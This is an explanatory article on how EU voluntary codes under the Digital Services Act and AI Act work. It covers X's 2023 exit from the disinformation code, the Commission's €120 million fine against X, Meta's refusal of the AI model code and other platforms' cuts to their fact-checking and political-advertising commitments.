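# Company refusals and withdrawals from EU codes for online platforms and AI models

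## How EU codes work for platforms and for AI models

The European Union regulates online platforms through the Digital Services Act (DSA) and artificial intelligence through the AI Act. Both laws bind companies directly in every member state, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the parts that concern the largest firms. Each law also has voluntary codes that companies may sign. The DSA has codes on disinformation and on illegal hate speech. The AI Act has one for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, and one on labelling AI-generated content, published in June 2026.

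Some of the largest technology companies have refused these codes, signed only parts of them, or left after signing. X left the disinformation code in May 2023, according to *Fact-checking and content moderation* (Car, 2025), a note for the European Parliament's research service. Meta declined the AI model code in 2025 and signed the labelling code a year later. In each case, the underlying law still applied to the company. How the codes fit into the two laws determines what the company gave up and what the Commission could still do to it.

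Lawyers use the term co-regulation for an arrangement in which a law sets binding duties and a voluntary code, written with or by industry and others, spells out one accepted way to meet them. It lies between ordinary regulation, where officials write the detailed rules themselves, and self-regulation, where companies make promises with no law behind them. Co-regulation appeals to legislators because it lets them keep the duties in the law general. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against certain risks, but that wording doesn't specify how many fact-checkers a video platform needs in the month before an election. People who run platforms, study them or check facts professionally can fill in that detail and revise it faster than a parliament can amend a law. disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) lists Reporters without Borders, Adobe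 and the ratings firm NewsGuard among its signatories, along with the platforms.

The codes' obvious weakness is that signatories can leave. In a policy brief, the think tank interface also doubts that a code is really voluntary if platforms that stay out risk infringement proceedings, and warns that the codes may stay "performative" without stronger monitoring. Both criticisms can be true, of different companies or different parts of one code.

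### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, which are platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (roughly a tenth of the population) and that the Commission has designated as very large. According to European Sources Online, the law entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the Commission made the first designations on 25 April 2023. The law has covered all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024.

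Article 34 of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, and harm to public health and to minors. The article does not name disinformation but covers it through its effects, chiefly on elections and public debate. Platforms must assess how their recommendation algorithms, advertising systems and moderation affect these risks. Much false speech is lawful, but the duty applies whether or not a given post breaks the law.

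Article 35 requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found and gives eleven examples of measures, such as redesigning an interface or changing a recommendation algorithm. Point (h) is cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct. The measures "may include" any of these "where applicable", so a platform can in principle satisfy Article 35 without signing a code.

Under Article 45, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, encourage companies and others to draw up codes. Where a significant risk concerns several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to take part. A code should have clear objectives, indicators that measure progress, and regular reporting, and the Commission and the Board assess whether it does. The disinformation code began in 2018 as self-regulation, and its signatories strengthened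 it in 2022. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, reports that they asked for an assessment under Article 45 in October 2024. The Commission and the Board endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July.

A signatory of this code takes on commitments, which are general promises, and measures, which are specific actions under them, such as publishing the main parameters of the platform's recommender systems (Measure 18.1). Hermanns counts 43 commitments in the converted code. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025), by Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has signed the code, lists 44 commitments and 128 measures. Each platform chooses which to adopt and records its choices in a subscription document. Car notes that a platform may leave out commitments or measures it considers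 irrelevant to its service and explain why.

Conversion into a DSA code made platforms' commitments subject to audit. Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and point (1)(b) extends the audit to any commitments the platform has made under a code. The auditor gives an opinion on compliance of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. If it declines a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative it has chosen. The platform must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove passages it considers confidential, but the Commission still sees them.

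A bad audit of a code commitment does not itself lead to a fine. As a law-firm note on LexBlog correctly states, failing to comply with the disinformation code is not in itself an infringement of the DSA. Article 45's remedy for systematic failure is mild, since the Commission and the Board may "invite" the signatories to take the necessary action. A bad audit still puts indirect pressure on a platform, because a public finding that it neglected its own chosen measures against election disinformation could count against it if the Commission later examines whether its mitigation under Article 35 was effective.

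The audit under point (1)(b) also covers only what the platform has signed up to. If a platform drops a measure, the auditor no longer checks it, but the audit under point (1)(a) still covers the general duties on risk. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok all shortened their lists in January 2025, some months before the conversion took effect.

Recital 104 deals with companies that stay out. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the head of an EU law that explain its purpose; they guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. This one makes three separate points about codes on subjects such as disinformation:

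- The Commission may regard adherence to a code, and compliance with it, as an appropriate way of reducing risk.
- If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission could take this into account, where relevant, in deciding whether the platform has infringed the DSA.
- Joining a code and carrying it out does not by itself create a presumption that the platform complies with the law.

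On the second point, the Commission may weigh a refusal only when the platform's explanation is missing or poor. Article 35 sets the same standard for signatories and refusers, and recital 103 expressly protects the freedom to decide whether to participate. Democracy Reporting International describes an unexplained refusal as a potential violation, and holds that a platform outside the code must show that its own measures are equally or more effective. Neither claim is in the text. The interface brief's reading is closer to the law. It concludes that staying out does not necessarily mean non-compliance, but that the platform must explain how else it will meet its obligations.

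A code can carry more weight in one case, after the Commission has found that a very large platform infringed its systemic-risk duties. Article 75 then requires the company to submit an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a code. The Commission must take that commitment into account when it judges whether the plan is adequate, so a company in breach has reasons to sign that it lacked before.

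### AI models under the AI Act

Most early efforts to govern AI produced ethics guidelines and recommendations. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU instead chose binding rules. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates general-purpose AI models, among other things. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the law). The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example.

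Article 53 requires all providers of such models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source releases get some relief from these duties. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The duties in both articles have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

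Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the three-chapter code for AI models with input from industry and others. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

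That confirmation matters because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows such a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. Both providers have the same obligations but demonstrate compliance in different ways.

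Signing a code gives a company a recognised way to make its case that it complies with the law, but it does not create a "presumption of conformity", although lawyers' summaries sometimes say it does. That presumption comes from following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the regulator must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states explicitly that they do not grant the presumption.

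The more tangible benefits of signing come from how the Commission plans to enforce the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the code, and will treat a new signatory that has not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A provider outside the code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. A company that rejected the code may therefore still have to explain its conduct by detailed comparison with it. It may also face more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

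The FAQ states administrative policy. It gives no company a right to gentler treatment, and the Commission can revise it much more easily than the Act can be amended.

The labelling code is based on a separate provision, Article 50. Providers of generative AI systems must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, and deployers (those who use such a system in their own work) must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. The code has one section for each group. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission assesses whether adhering to the code is adequate to ensure compliance with these duties. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty.

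### Fines and fallback powers

Article 74 of the DSA allows the Commission to fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringing the Act. The fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information is up to 1%. The Commission may also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay to force a company to comply with a decision.

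The AI Act sets a lower ceiling on fines. Article 101 limits them to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. The same limit applies whether the provider has broken a substantive duty or has refused to give information or access to a model. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider has made in a code, so signing one can affect the amount. Breaches of the labelling duties carry the same maximum under Article 99, with lower limits for small firms. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone enforces those duties against providers whose AI systems run on their own models or form part of a very large platform, which covers most of the big companies.

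Article 56 in its 2024 form also empowered the Commission to approve a code by implementing act (a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in the main law), giving the code "general validity" within the EU. The article did not define what this would have meant for a provider that had declined to sign. The EU removed the power with effect from 27 July 2026, reasoning that codes with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission now publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate instead.

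The Commission still has a second power under the current wording, which *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces. It can impose common rules by implementing act if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The amended Article 50 contains a similar power for labelling. The Article 56 power was a real threat while the experts were drafting, because a failed code could have led to binding rules written by the Commission. It is much less of a threat to a single company that refuses, because the conditions concern whether the code exists and is adequate, and Meta's refusal of an adequate code does not meet them.

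### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The disinformation code begins as industry self-regulation |
| 2022 | Signatories strengthen the disinformation code; the DSA enters into force on 16 November |
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates the first very large platforms |
| May 2023 | X leaves the disinformation code |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA begins to apply to all online intermediaries |
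| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok reduce their commitments under the disinformation code |
| 1 July 2025 | The disinformation code becomes a code of conduct under the DSA |
| 10 July 2025 | The AI model code appears; Meta declines it and xAI signs one chapter |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
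| June 2026 | The labelling code appears; Meta later signs it |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus removes the Commission's power to give codes general validity |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models |

### What a signature adds

Companies can sign either code in part and leave when they like. The preamble of the disinformation code contains a right to withdraw, and the European Commission confirms that a signatory of the AI model code may withdraw its signature at any time. Partial signing has greater legal consequences under the AI model code. A platform can drop a single measure from the disinformation code, give its reasons in the subscription document, and lose very little in law. An AI developer chooses by chapter, and for any chapter it leaves out it loses the easier way of demonstrating compliance. xAI, Elon Musk's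 AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by alternative adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

On paper, signing therefore adds work for platforms and reduces it for AI developers. A platform that signs the disinformation code makes specific promises, which are audited annually, on top of its existing legal duties. In return it gets some assurance that the Commission may regard the code as good mitigation, with an explicit warning that taking part proves nothing by itself. A platform that stays out needs a decent explanation. An AI developer that signs the model code is supposed to have less work because it can point to a text the Commission has already judged adequate, while one that refuses has to build its own case and can expect more questions.

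How much the AI code reduces the work of complying with the Act depends on the company. The Act's articles are short and the code is detailed, so a developer confident that its existing practice satisfies the articles might find the code more burdensome. If it relied on that practice instead, it would risk the AI Office disagreeing.

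## X leaves the disinformation code, 2023

X, then called Twitter, signed the disinformation code in 2018. Google and Meta also signed, according to *EU* (2023), a report by the German public broadcaster DW. By early 2023 the code called on signatories to track political advertising, stop disinformation from earning money and work with fact-checkers. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022 and inherited the previous management's promises.

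Twitter's reporting soon reflected its change of owner. Signatories regularly report to the Commission on what they have done under the code. Among the reports the Commission published in February 2023, Twitter's was the only incomplete one from a major platform. It was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers, according to a Bloomberg story in The Irish Times, *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*. Musk had cut thousands of jobs, and the company's entire Brussels office had gone. Lack of staff might well explain the missing data, but it explains the missing commitment less well, because writing one would have taken little work.

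Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, announced Twitter's withdrawal from the code in a post on Twitter on the evening of Friday 26 May 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Twitter leaves code of practice on disinformation* (2023). He wrote, "You can run but you can't hide," and added that the company's obligations remained. Twitter had not confirmed the withdrawal when DW reported it the next day, and neither The Irish Times nor Agence Europe carried an explanation from the company. Pingen's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) later said that X itself had announced the withdrawal, but the first reports all attribute the news to Breton.

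X was still in the code in early 2023, when it owed the Commission a report. The Commission complained about gaps in that report, which it would have had no reason to do if X had already left. Some accounts nevertheless put the departure in 2022. Kroet wrote in *Online platforms disinformation code going formal, but X is out*, a Euronews article from February 2025, that X left when Musk bought the company.

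Breton was right that Twitter was abandoning voluntary commitments three months before binding duties on much the same subject applied to it. But he overstated the law a little when he wrote that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation on 25 August. The DSA covers disinformation only where it adds to a systemic risk, and the Commission's later decision on X gives the starting date as 28 August.

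X faced no immediate consequences for leaving. The remaining signatories continued with the code and met Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, on 5 June. Pingen reports that Jourová thought progress was too slow, especially on pro-Kremlin propaganda and independent access to data. On 26 September Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok delivered their second set of reports, the first to cover a full six months. X delivered none, so outsiders could no longer compare its efforts against disinformation with its competitors'. By then, however, the Commission was asking X for information under the DSA.

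### The Commission opens proceedings

*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025), which eventually fined X, sets out the sequence of events. X missed the 28 August 2023 deadline for its first risk assessment. On 5 September, less than four months after X left the code, the Commission sent it questions about its systemic risks, particularly those to civic discourse and elections, which were central to the code. X submitted the assessment on 14 September and answered the questions on 20 September.

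On 12 October, the Commission sent X a formal request for information covering ten articles of the DSA. Its concerns included the spread of illegal content about Hamas's attack on Israel five days earlier. X replied in two parts, in October and November.

On 18 December 2023 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, the first under the DSA. *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* describes the suspected breaches. Some concerned illegal content, including whether X had enough moderators and handled users' complaints properly. Others concerned "information manipulation", the Commission's term for organised attempts to mislead the public. The Commission would examine whether X's Community Notes worked in the EU, along with X's policies on risks to elections and public debate. The case also covered the design of the blue checkmark, the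 archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data.

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write notes to go under misleading posts and rate notes written by others. X displays a note only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. Verfassungsblog's *Putting X's Community Notes to the Test* (2024), a legal analysis written soon after the proceedings opened, treats whether X does enough against disinformation as a question under Articles 34 and 35, which require it to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, X may use volunteers instead of professional fact-checkers as long as the result reduces the risk.

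The Commission did not mention X's withdrawal from the code when it announced the proceedings against the company. By July 2024 it had also opened proceedings against two signatories, TikTok and Meta.

### The fine of December 2025

On 12 July 2024 the Commission sent X preliminary findings, a formal statement of the breaches it believes it can prove, to which the company may reply. The findings covered only the checkmark, the advertising archive and data access (European Commission, *Commission sends preliminary findings to X*, 2024). The investigation into illegal content and information manipulation continued. The same day, the Commission extended the proceedings to Musk personally and to every company he controls.

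Almost seventeen months later, on 5 December 2025, the Commission confirmed all three findings and fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), describes the findings as breaches of X's transparency obligations. *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025), a post on the legal blog Cases of Note, breaks the fine down into €45 million for the checkmark, €40 million for data access and €35 million for the advertising archive. The total was well below the ceiling of 6% of worldwide turnover.

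The checkmark used to mean that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. Under Musk, anyone could buy it. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, which the Commission thought was too little to verify anyone's identity. X also displayed paying accounts' replies more prominently. The Commission concluded that X was deceiving users by keeping the look of the old badge after changing what it stood for, which violated the ban on deceptive design in Article 25(1) of the DSA.

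Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a searchable, reliable public archive of the advertisements they carry. The Commission found that X's archive was neither, and rejected X's defence based on the conclusions of its independent audit. The decision has some bearing on the codes, since an annual audit is now the main check on what signatories promise, and the Commission was evidently willing to reach its own view rather than rely on the auditor's.

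The breach on data access concerned Article 40(12), which gives qualified researchers access to a platform's public data. X's terms of service forbade them to scrape the data (copy it automatically from the site), and its official process for granting access was slow and restrictive. Part of X's defence was that, in about the first ten weeks after the duty took effect, researchers could have applied through an email address for EU questions.

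The three breaches relate to disinformation, and the code covers some of the same issues. Malicious accounts can use a bought checkmark to look trustworthy, and researchers who study false stories need data and a record of who paid for which advertisement. But the Commission did not decide whether X does enough about disinformation. Articles 25, 39 and 40 applied to X whether or not it had signed the code, so X would have been just as exposed to the fine if it had stayed and run its checkmark, advertisement archive and data access in the same way.

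| Part of the case | DSA articles | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | 25(1) | Breach found, €45 million, challenged in court |
| Researchers' access to data | 40(12) | Breach found, €40 million, challenged in court; action plan accepted |
| Advertising archive | 39 | Breach found, €35 million, challenged in court; action plan accepted |
| Illegal content and users' complaints | 16, 34 and 35 | Outside the 2025 decision |
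| Information manipulation, including Community Notes | 34 and 35 | No decision |

### The undecided part

The Commission has been investigating Community Notes for almost three years without announcing a result. In January 2026, it extended the case, which dates from 2023, to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, and opened a separate investigation into X's use of the chatbot Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

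The transparency breaches came first because they are easier to prove. Officials can open an advertising archive and try to search it, and the Commission did test X's systems itself. To show that X has done too little about disinformation, the Commission must establish both that the platform creates a serious risk to elections or public debate and that the measures X took were not reasonable and effective. Much of the speech in question is also lawful, so a finding against X on disinformation would expose the Commission to accusations of policing opinions.

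Politics may add to the caution. Chan's Associated Press report, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, noted that even the transparency fine risked renewed tension with Washington over free speech. Vergnolle (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, that the US administration was putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement. Vergnolle worries that if the Commission can't secure meaningful consequences over sexual images of children, where the illegality is least in doubt, it will have little hope with contested risks such as disinformation.

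Leaving the code could still count against X in this part of the case. Under recital 104 of the DSA, the Commission may take into account an unexplained refusal of its invitation to join a code. X's silence seems to fit that description, but X left before the DSA's duties applied to it, and the disinformation code did not become a DSA code until July 2025. The Commission would do better to rely on X's absence after that date, and it would need to have invited X to take part. Even then, the refusal could support a finding that X's own measures were inadequate but could not replace one.

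### The appeal and the action plan

X and its owners took their challenges to the General Court, the EU court that first hears such cases, on 16 February 2026. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases: one by X's Irish company and its parent X Holdings, one by X.AI Holdings (which owns X Holdings), and one by Musk.

Much of the argument is about who should pay. The Commission had addressed its decision to all four of them as a single "provider" of X. It borrowed this approach from competition law, where a parent company is normally liable for a subsidiary it controls. The choice affects the maximum fine as well as who owes it, because the ceiling is 6% of the provider's turnover, and a larger group has more turnover. X.AI Holdings argues that the DSA contains no such doctrine, that the Commission never designated it as a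 provider, and that the fine covers a period before it existed, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the case.

In the notice's one plea about free speech, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission's reading of the ban on deceptive design conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech. ADF International, a legal group backing the appeal, goes further in its press release *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), calling the whole DSA a censorship law. That description fits the breaches in this decision poorly, because providing a searchable archive of advertisements and free data for researchers doesn't remove any posts. The free-speech argument is slightly stronger on the checkmark, since the badge affects how readers judge a speaker, but the Commission objected to a misleading label, not to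 anything the account holders wrote.

X has continued to deal with the Commission over compliance despite its appeal. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan for the archive and data access. X promised to improve search, give more information about each advertisement, provide free data to eligible researchers and end its contractual ban on their scraping. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of its audit provisions. In accepting the plan, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

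X had already been fined, and its plan was awaiting approval. X could have offered in the plan to join a code of conduct, but the Commission listed no such promise among X's measures, and no return to the disinformation code was announced.

### Free expression and Community Notes

X has not made its own case for leaving the code, so others have inferred one from Musk's general views. DW reported in 2023 that Musk wanted Twitter to be a digital town square that puts freedom of speech first. The company had rolled back its earlier rules on misinformation. Posts containing false news would stay up with corrections attached, often from other users, and the platform would limit the reach of extremely negative or hateful posts.

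There is a respectable argument for leaving the code. It deals largely with lawful speech and asks platforms to rely on professional fact-checkers, whom users did not choose and may not trust. When the Commission brought the code under the DSA, it said the code would become a benchmark for judging platforms' compliance. A company could reasonably fear that a voluntary promise about lawful speech would become an official standard. X's Community Notes avoids some of these problems because nobody at X or in Brussels decides which claims are false, and the post remains available for readers to judge.

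The free-speech argument doesn't explain why Twitter left the code altogether. It could have dropped only the commitments on fact-checking and kept those on political advertising or on the money behind disinformation, which raise fewer concerns about speech. Even fact-checkers' labels don't necessarily lead to posts being removed. A partial exit would have matched Musk's stated principles more closely. Leaving completely also freed Twitter from the code's reports, and it had already struggled to produce a full one.

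Community Notes can do the job of fact-checkers only if readers take a note seriously enough to doubt the post, or at least not to share it, and the note appears while people are still reading the post. X's rule for displaying notes probably helps with trust, because a note that satisfies people from opposing camps is harder to dismiss as partisan. But the rule also delays notes, because volunteers have to notice the post, write a note and gather enough ratings from people who usually disagree. By then, a false story may have reached most of its audience. On bitterly divisive subjects, raters may never agree, in which case the note stays hidden. Wars and elections, the subjects that worry the Commission most, are often this divisive.

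The Commission is asking about effectiveness in the EU, which is a harder test because a system that finds enough volunteers with differing views in English may not find them in Slovene or Latvian. Professional fact-checkers are also scarce in small languages, and they are slow. But a platform that pays for fact-checking can pay for more before an election, while X can't require volunteers to contribute.

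Settling whether Community Notes works would require a sample of false posts and a record of how many received a visible note, how many people saw each post before the note appeared, and how far sharing fell afterwards. X publishes the notes and their ratings, so researchers can tell which posts received a visible note and when. The other two measures require audience data. Cases of Note reports that the Commission criticised X for failing to give researchers data on views and likes. If Community Notes works as well as X's supporters believe, those data would be some of the best evidence for it.

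### X and the hate-speech code

X has not refused every code under the DSA. In January 2025 the Commission brought a code on illegal hate speech, whose first version dates from 2016, under the Act. Kroet lists X among its signatories, along with Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The disinformation code went through the same process a month later, but X was not among its 42 signatories, according to The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*.

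The most likely explanation is that the hate-speech code concerns posts that are already illegal. The DSA requires platforms to have a system for receiving reports of illegal content and to act on them, so a promise to handle reports of illegal hate speech adds fairly little to X's existing obligations. The code also does not require judging whether a lawful post is true. Someone who thinks the law should set the only limits on speech can sign it without much embarrassment, whereas the disinformation code asks for action against posts that are legal.

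X also had a practical reason to sign. In January 2025 the Commission was still investigating X's handling of illegal content, and joining a recognised code might help show that the company took the problem seriously. The Commission had been investigating X over disinformation for just as long, but X did not return to the disinformation code. This suggests that the content of the two codes mattered more to X than pleasing the Commission.

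The explanation is imperfect, because many defenders of free speech dislike European hate-speech laws at least as much as fact-checking. A company that sees the DSA as censorship might have been expected to stay out of both codes. Habit may have played a part, since Twitter had belonged to the hate-speech code since 2016 and only had to stay in it. The Commission cannot compel X to belong to the disinformation code. An EU official told Kroet, about companies that want to drop out, that the Commission "cannot force them to stay in".

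## Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok cut their commitments, 2025

X left the disinformation code. Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok stayed, but in January 2025 all four signed new subscription documents with fewer commitments than in 2022. Microsoft's advertising business and Bing signed on 13 January, LinkedIn (also owned by Microsoft) and Google on 15 January, TikTok on 17 January and Meta on 20 January. The Commission published the documents on 22 January. According to EUbusiness, the signatories were also filing papers that month to support their request to make the code a DSA code of conduct. The platforms cut their commitments shortly before independent auditors could start checking them.

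The form has a row for each commitment and measure, with space for the company's reasons for declining. Recital 104 of the DSA covers unexplained refusals to join a code. It is unclear whether it also applies to a signatory that drops half its measures, but a platform that has recorded a good reason is legally safer either way.

### Counting the cuts

Democracy Reporting International compared the 2022 and 2025 forms for eleven services and counted how many of 132 items each service had taken on. The items were the code's 128 measures and the four commitments that have no measures beneath them. The average per service fell from 76.8 in 2022 to 52.8 in 2025, a drop of 31%.

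| Company | Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | 57% |
| Microsoft | Bing | 75 | 33 | 56% |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | 53% |
| Google | Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | 39% |
| Google | YouTube | 77 | 58 | 25% |
| Google | Google Search | 70 | 55 | 21% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | 37% |
| Meta | Instagram | 113 | 96 | 15% |
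| Meta | Facebook | 112 | 96 | 14% |
| Meta | WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | 9% |
| Meta | Messenger | 34 | 31 | 9% |

Subscriptions to fact-checking measures fell the most, by 64%. The average service had signed up to 6.6 of the code's twelve fact-checking measures in 2022 and 2.4 in 2025. Across eleven services, that is a drop from 73 subscriptions to 26. Facebook and Instagram each kept nine and TikTok kept eight, while the other eight services had none left.

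Promises about political advertising fell by 55% and those about support for researchers by 52%, while those about the task force that runs the code fell by only 5%. About half of the measures LinkedIn kept concern how the code is run, including its website, meetings and reports.

The count gives every measure the same weight, so a promise to pay fact-checkers counts as much as a promise to attend meetings. It also gives every service the same weight. Microsoft's three services account for 122 of the 264 lost subscriptions, almost half, compared with 61 for Google, 42 for TikTok and 39 for Meta. Microsoft's services include an advertising network and a search engine with a far smaller audience than Google's.

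Some differences reflect only how the companies filled in their forms. Meta (2025) stayed signed up to Commitment 39, on reports due in the code's first months, while TikTok (2025) marked it as lapsed, so TikTok's count is one lower. The count also treats conditional commitments as full ones, which overstates what both companies promised on fact-checking.

### Google and Microsoft leave the fact-checking chapter

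Platforms that sign up to the fact-checking chapter commit to cooperate with European fact-checkers on a financially sustainable basis, use their work in every member state and language, and give fact-checkers the information they need. Google and Microsoft dropped every commitment in the chapter.

Google (2025) gave the same reason three times: complying was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for YouTube and Search to reduce the risk of disinformation. Democracy Reporting International paraphrases this as "neither relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which is a stronger claim, because Google said only that fact-checking did not meet all three criteria together. Signatories are asked on the form to comment on relevance and pertinence, so Google's answer more or less repeated the question. Google added that Search and YouTube offer users other ways to assess accuracy but named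 none in these entries. Car identifies one, the notes that some YouTube users can add to videos.

Google declined to notify website owners when Search demotes their pages, on the grounds that most of them have no account or contract with Search. Its entry on fact-checking gives no reason as concrete, and Google did not explain what had changed since 2022, when it accepted measures in the same chapter. It would have given a better explanation by arguing that Search already leads people to fact-checkers' articles, or that corrections do less good in elections, when, as Car notes, beliefs tend to prevail over facts.

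LinkedIn (2025) described itself as a real-name network where people post in front of colleagues and employers and mostly keep to professional subjects. It rated its "residual" risk of disinformation affecting elections, public health or public security "Low" and argued that the measures were disproportionate to that risk. Democracy Reporting International checked LinkedIn's August 2024 risk assessment, which had rated election misinformation as "likely" and its severity as "critical", for an overall rating of "high".

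The two ratings may both be right. Residual risk is what remains after a company's safeguards, and the "high" rating probably describes the risk before them. But according to the same assessment, LinkedIn's safeguards include outside fact-checkers and a collection of fact-checking resources in several languages. If fact-checkers help reduce the risk from high to low, the low risk is a poor reason to refuse to commit to using them. LinkedIn's best reply would be that the code asks for far more than the company does now, including sustainable funding and coverage of every EU language. That would justify dropping only part of the chapter.

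LinkedIn also marked the commitment on using fact-checkers' work as not applicable, because it removes disinformation instead of labelling it. But someone still has to decide that a post is false before LinkedIn removes it, and the commitment covers a platform's internal processes as well as labels. Removing a post restricts speech more than labelling it does, so LinkedIn's position has little in common with X's.

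A professional audience does not keep every false story off LinkedIn. Democracy Reporting International cites a BBC report about the fatal stabbings at a children's dance class in Britain in July 2024. A LinkedIn post falsely alleged that the suspect was an illegal immigrant, the claim went viral on other platforms, and riots followed. One case is little evidence of how common false posts are on LinkedIn, but a platform with few of them can still be the source of a damaging one.

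Bing's reasons differed from LinkedIn's, although Democracy Reporting International describes them as the same. Microsoft argued that a search engine neither hosts posts nor lets users share them, so Bing has nothing to attach a fact-check to. It added that people may have valid reasons for looking up false material. These arguments are a good reason for refusing measures about labels, but a weaker one for refusing the commitment to support fact-checkers, because a search engine that tries to rank reliable pages first benefits when fact-checkers write them.

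Bing also declined the commitment on AI-generated content, saying that it does not "disseminate" content. That is a fair reason for ordinary search results, but less clearly so for text that Bing's own AI features produce. The Commission had already begun enforcement steps against Bing in 2024 over suspected risks from generative AI, according to Democracy Reporting International.

### Platforms that ban political advertising

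Google, TikTok and Microsoft all cited bans on political ads to justify their cuts to the political advertising chapter. Democracy Reporting International concluded that all three had withdrawn from the whole chapter, but Microsoft kept two of the chapter's measures for both LinkedIn and its advertising business (Microsoft, 2025). Measure 5.1 commits a platform to state clearly which political ads it allows or prohibits. Measure 7.3, as LinkedIn applies it, concerns reports of ads that may break its rules.

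These measures matter most on a platform with a ban. Microsoft's choice weakens Google and TikTok's argument that the entire chapter was irrelevant to them.

TikTok bans political ads, but Democracy Reporting International repeatedly found them on the platform before 2025. In late 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election after reports of influence operations. The Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok, which cover its policies on political ads and paid political content, according to the digital-rights group EFF. A few weeks later TikTok dropped all its commitments on political advertising. It promised to "endeavour" to keep publishing its enforcement figures in another part of its reports, but such a loose promise is hard to audit.

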